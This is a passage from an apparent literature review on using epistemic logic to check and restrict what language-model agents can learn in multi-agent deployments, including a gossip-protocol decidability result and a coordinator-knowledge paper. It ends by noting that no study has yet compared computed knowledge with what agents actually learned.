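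Nasiri and colleagues prove that a program can always check these conditions if they concern who holds which secrets, or what an agent knows about who holds them. The result still holds if agents consider some call histories more likely than others, as long as every possible history has a probability above zero.

The paper's example of a long-term goal is for everyone to learn every secret, but the same language could express the bidders' restriction. The program would block any call between two agents that together hold both ownership entries. But the proof does not cover free-form messages, tool use or the exchange of contacts. The paper also describes only a design and does not report a working system.

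*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* derives what agents know from how they are connected and uses this to estimate errors and costs. It proves that a coordinator receiving every worker's output gains the workers' distributed knowledge of any fact those outputs determine. The paper treats this as an advantage because the coordinator can spot inconsistencies. But if the outputs together reveal a fact the coordinator is not allowed to learn, the same result means there is a leak.

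These papers apply parts of epistemic logic to language-model agents, but none uses a deployed system's links and starting facts to compute which agents could learn a restricted fact. No published study appears to have done this for a language-model deployment and then compared the results with what the agents actually learned.
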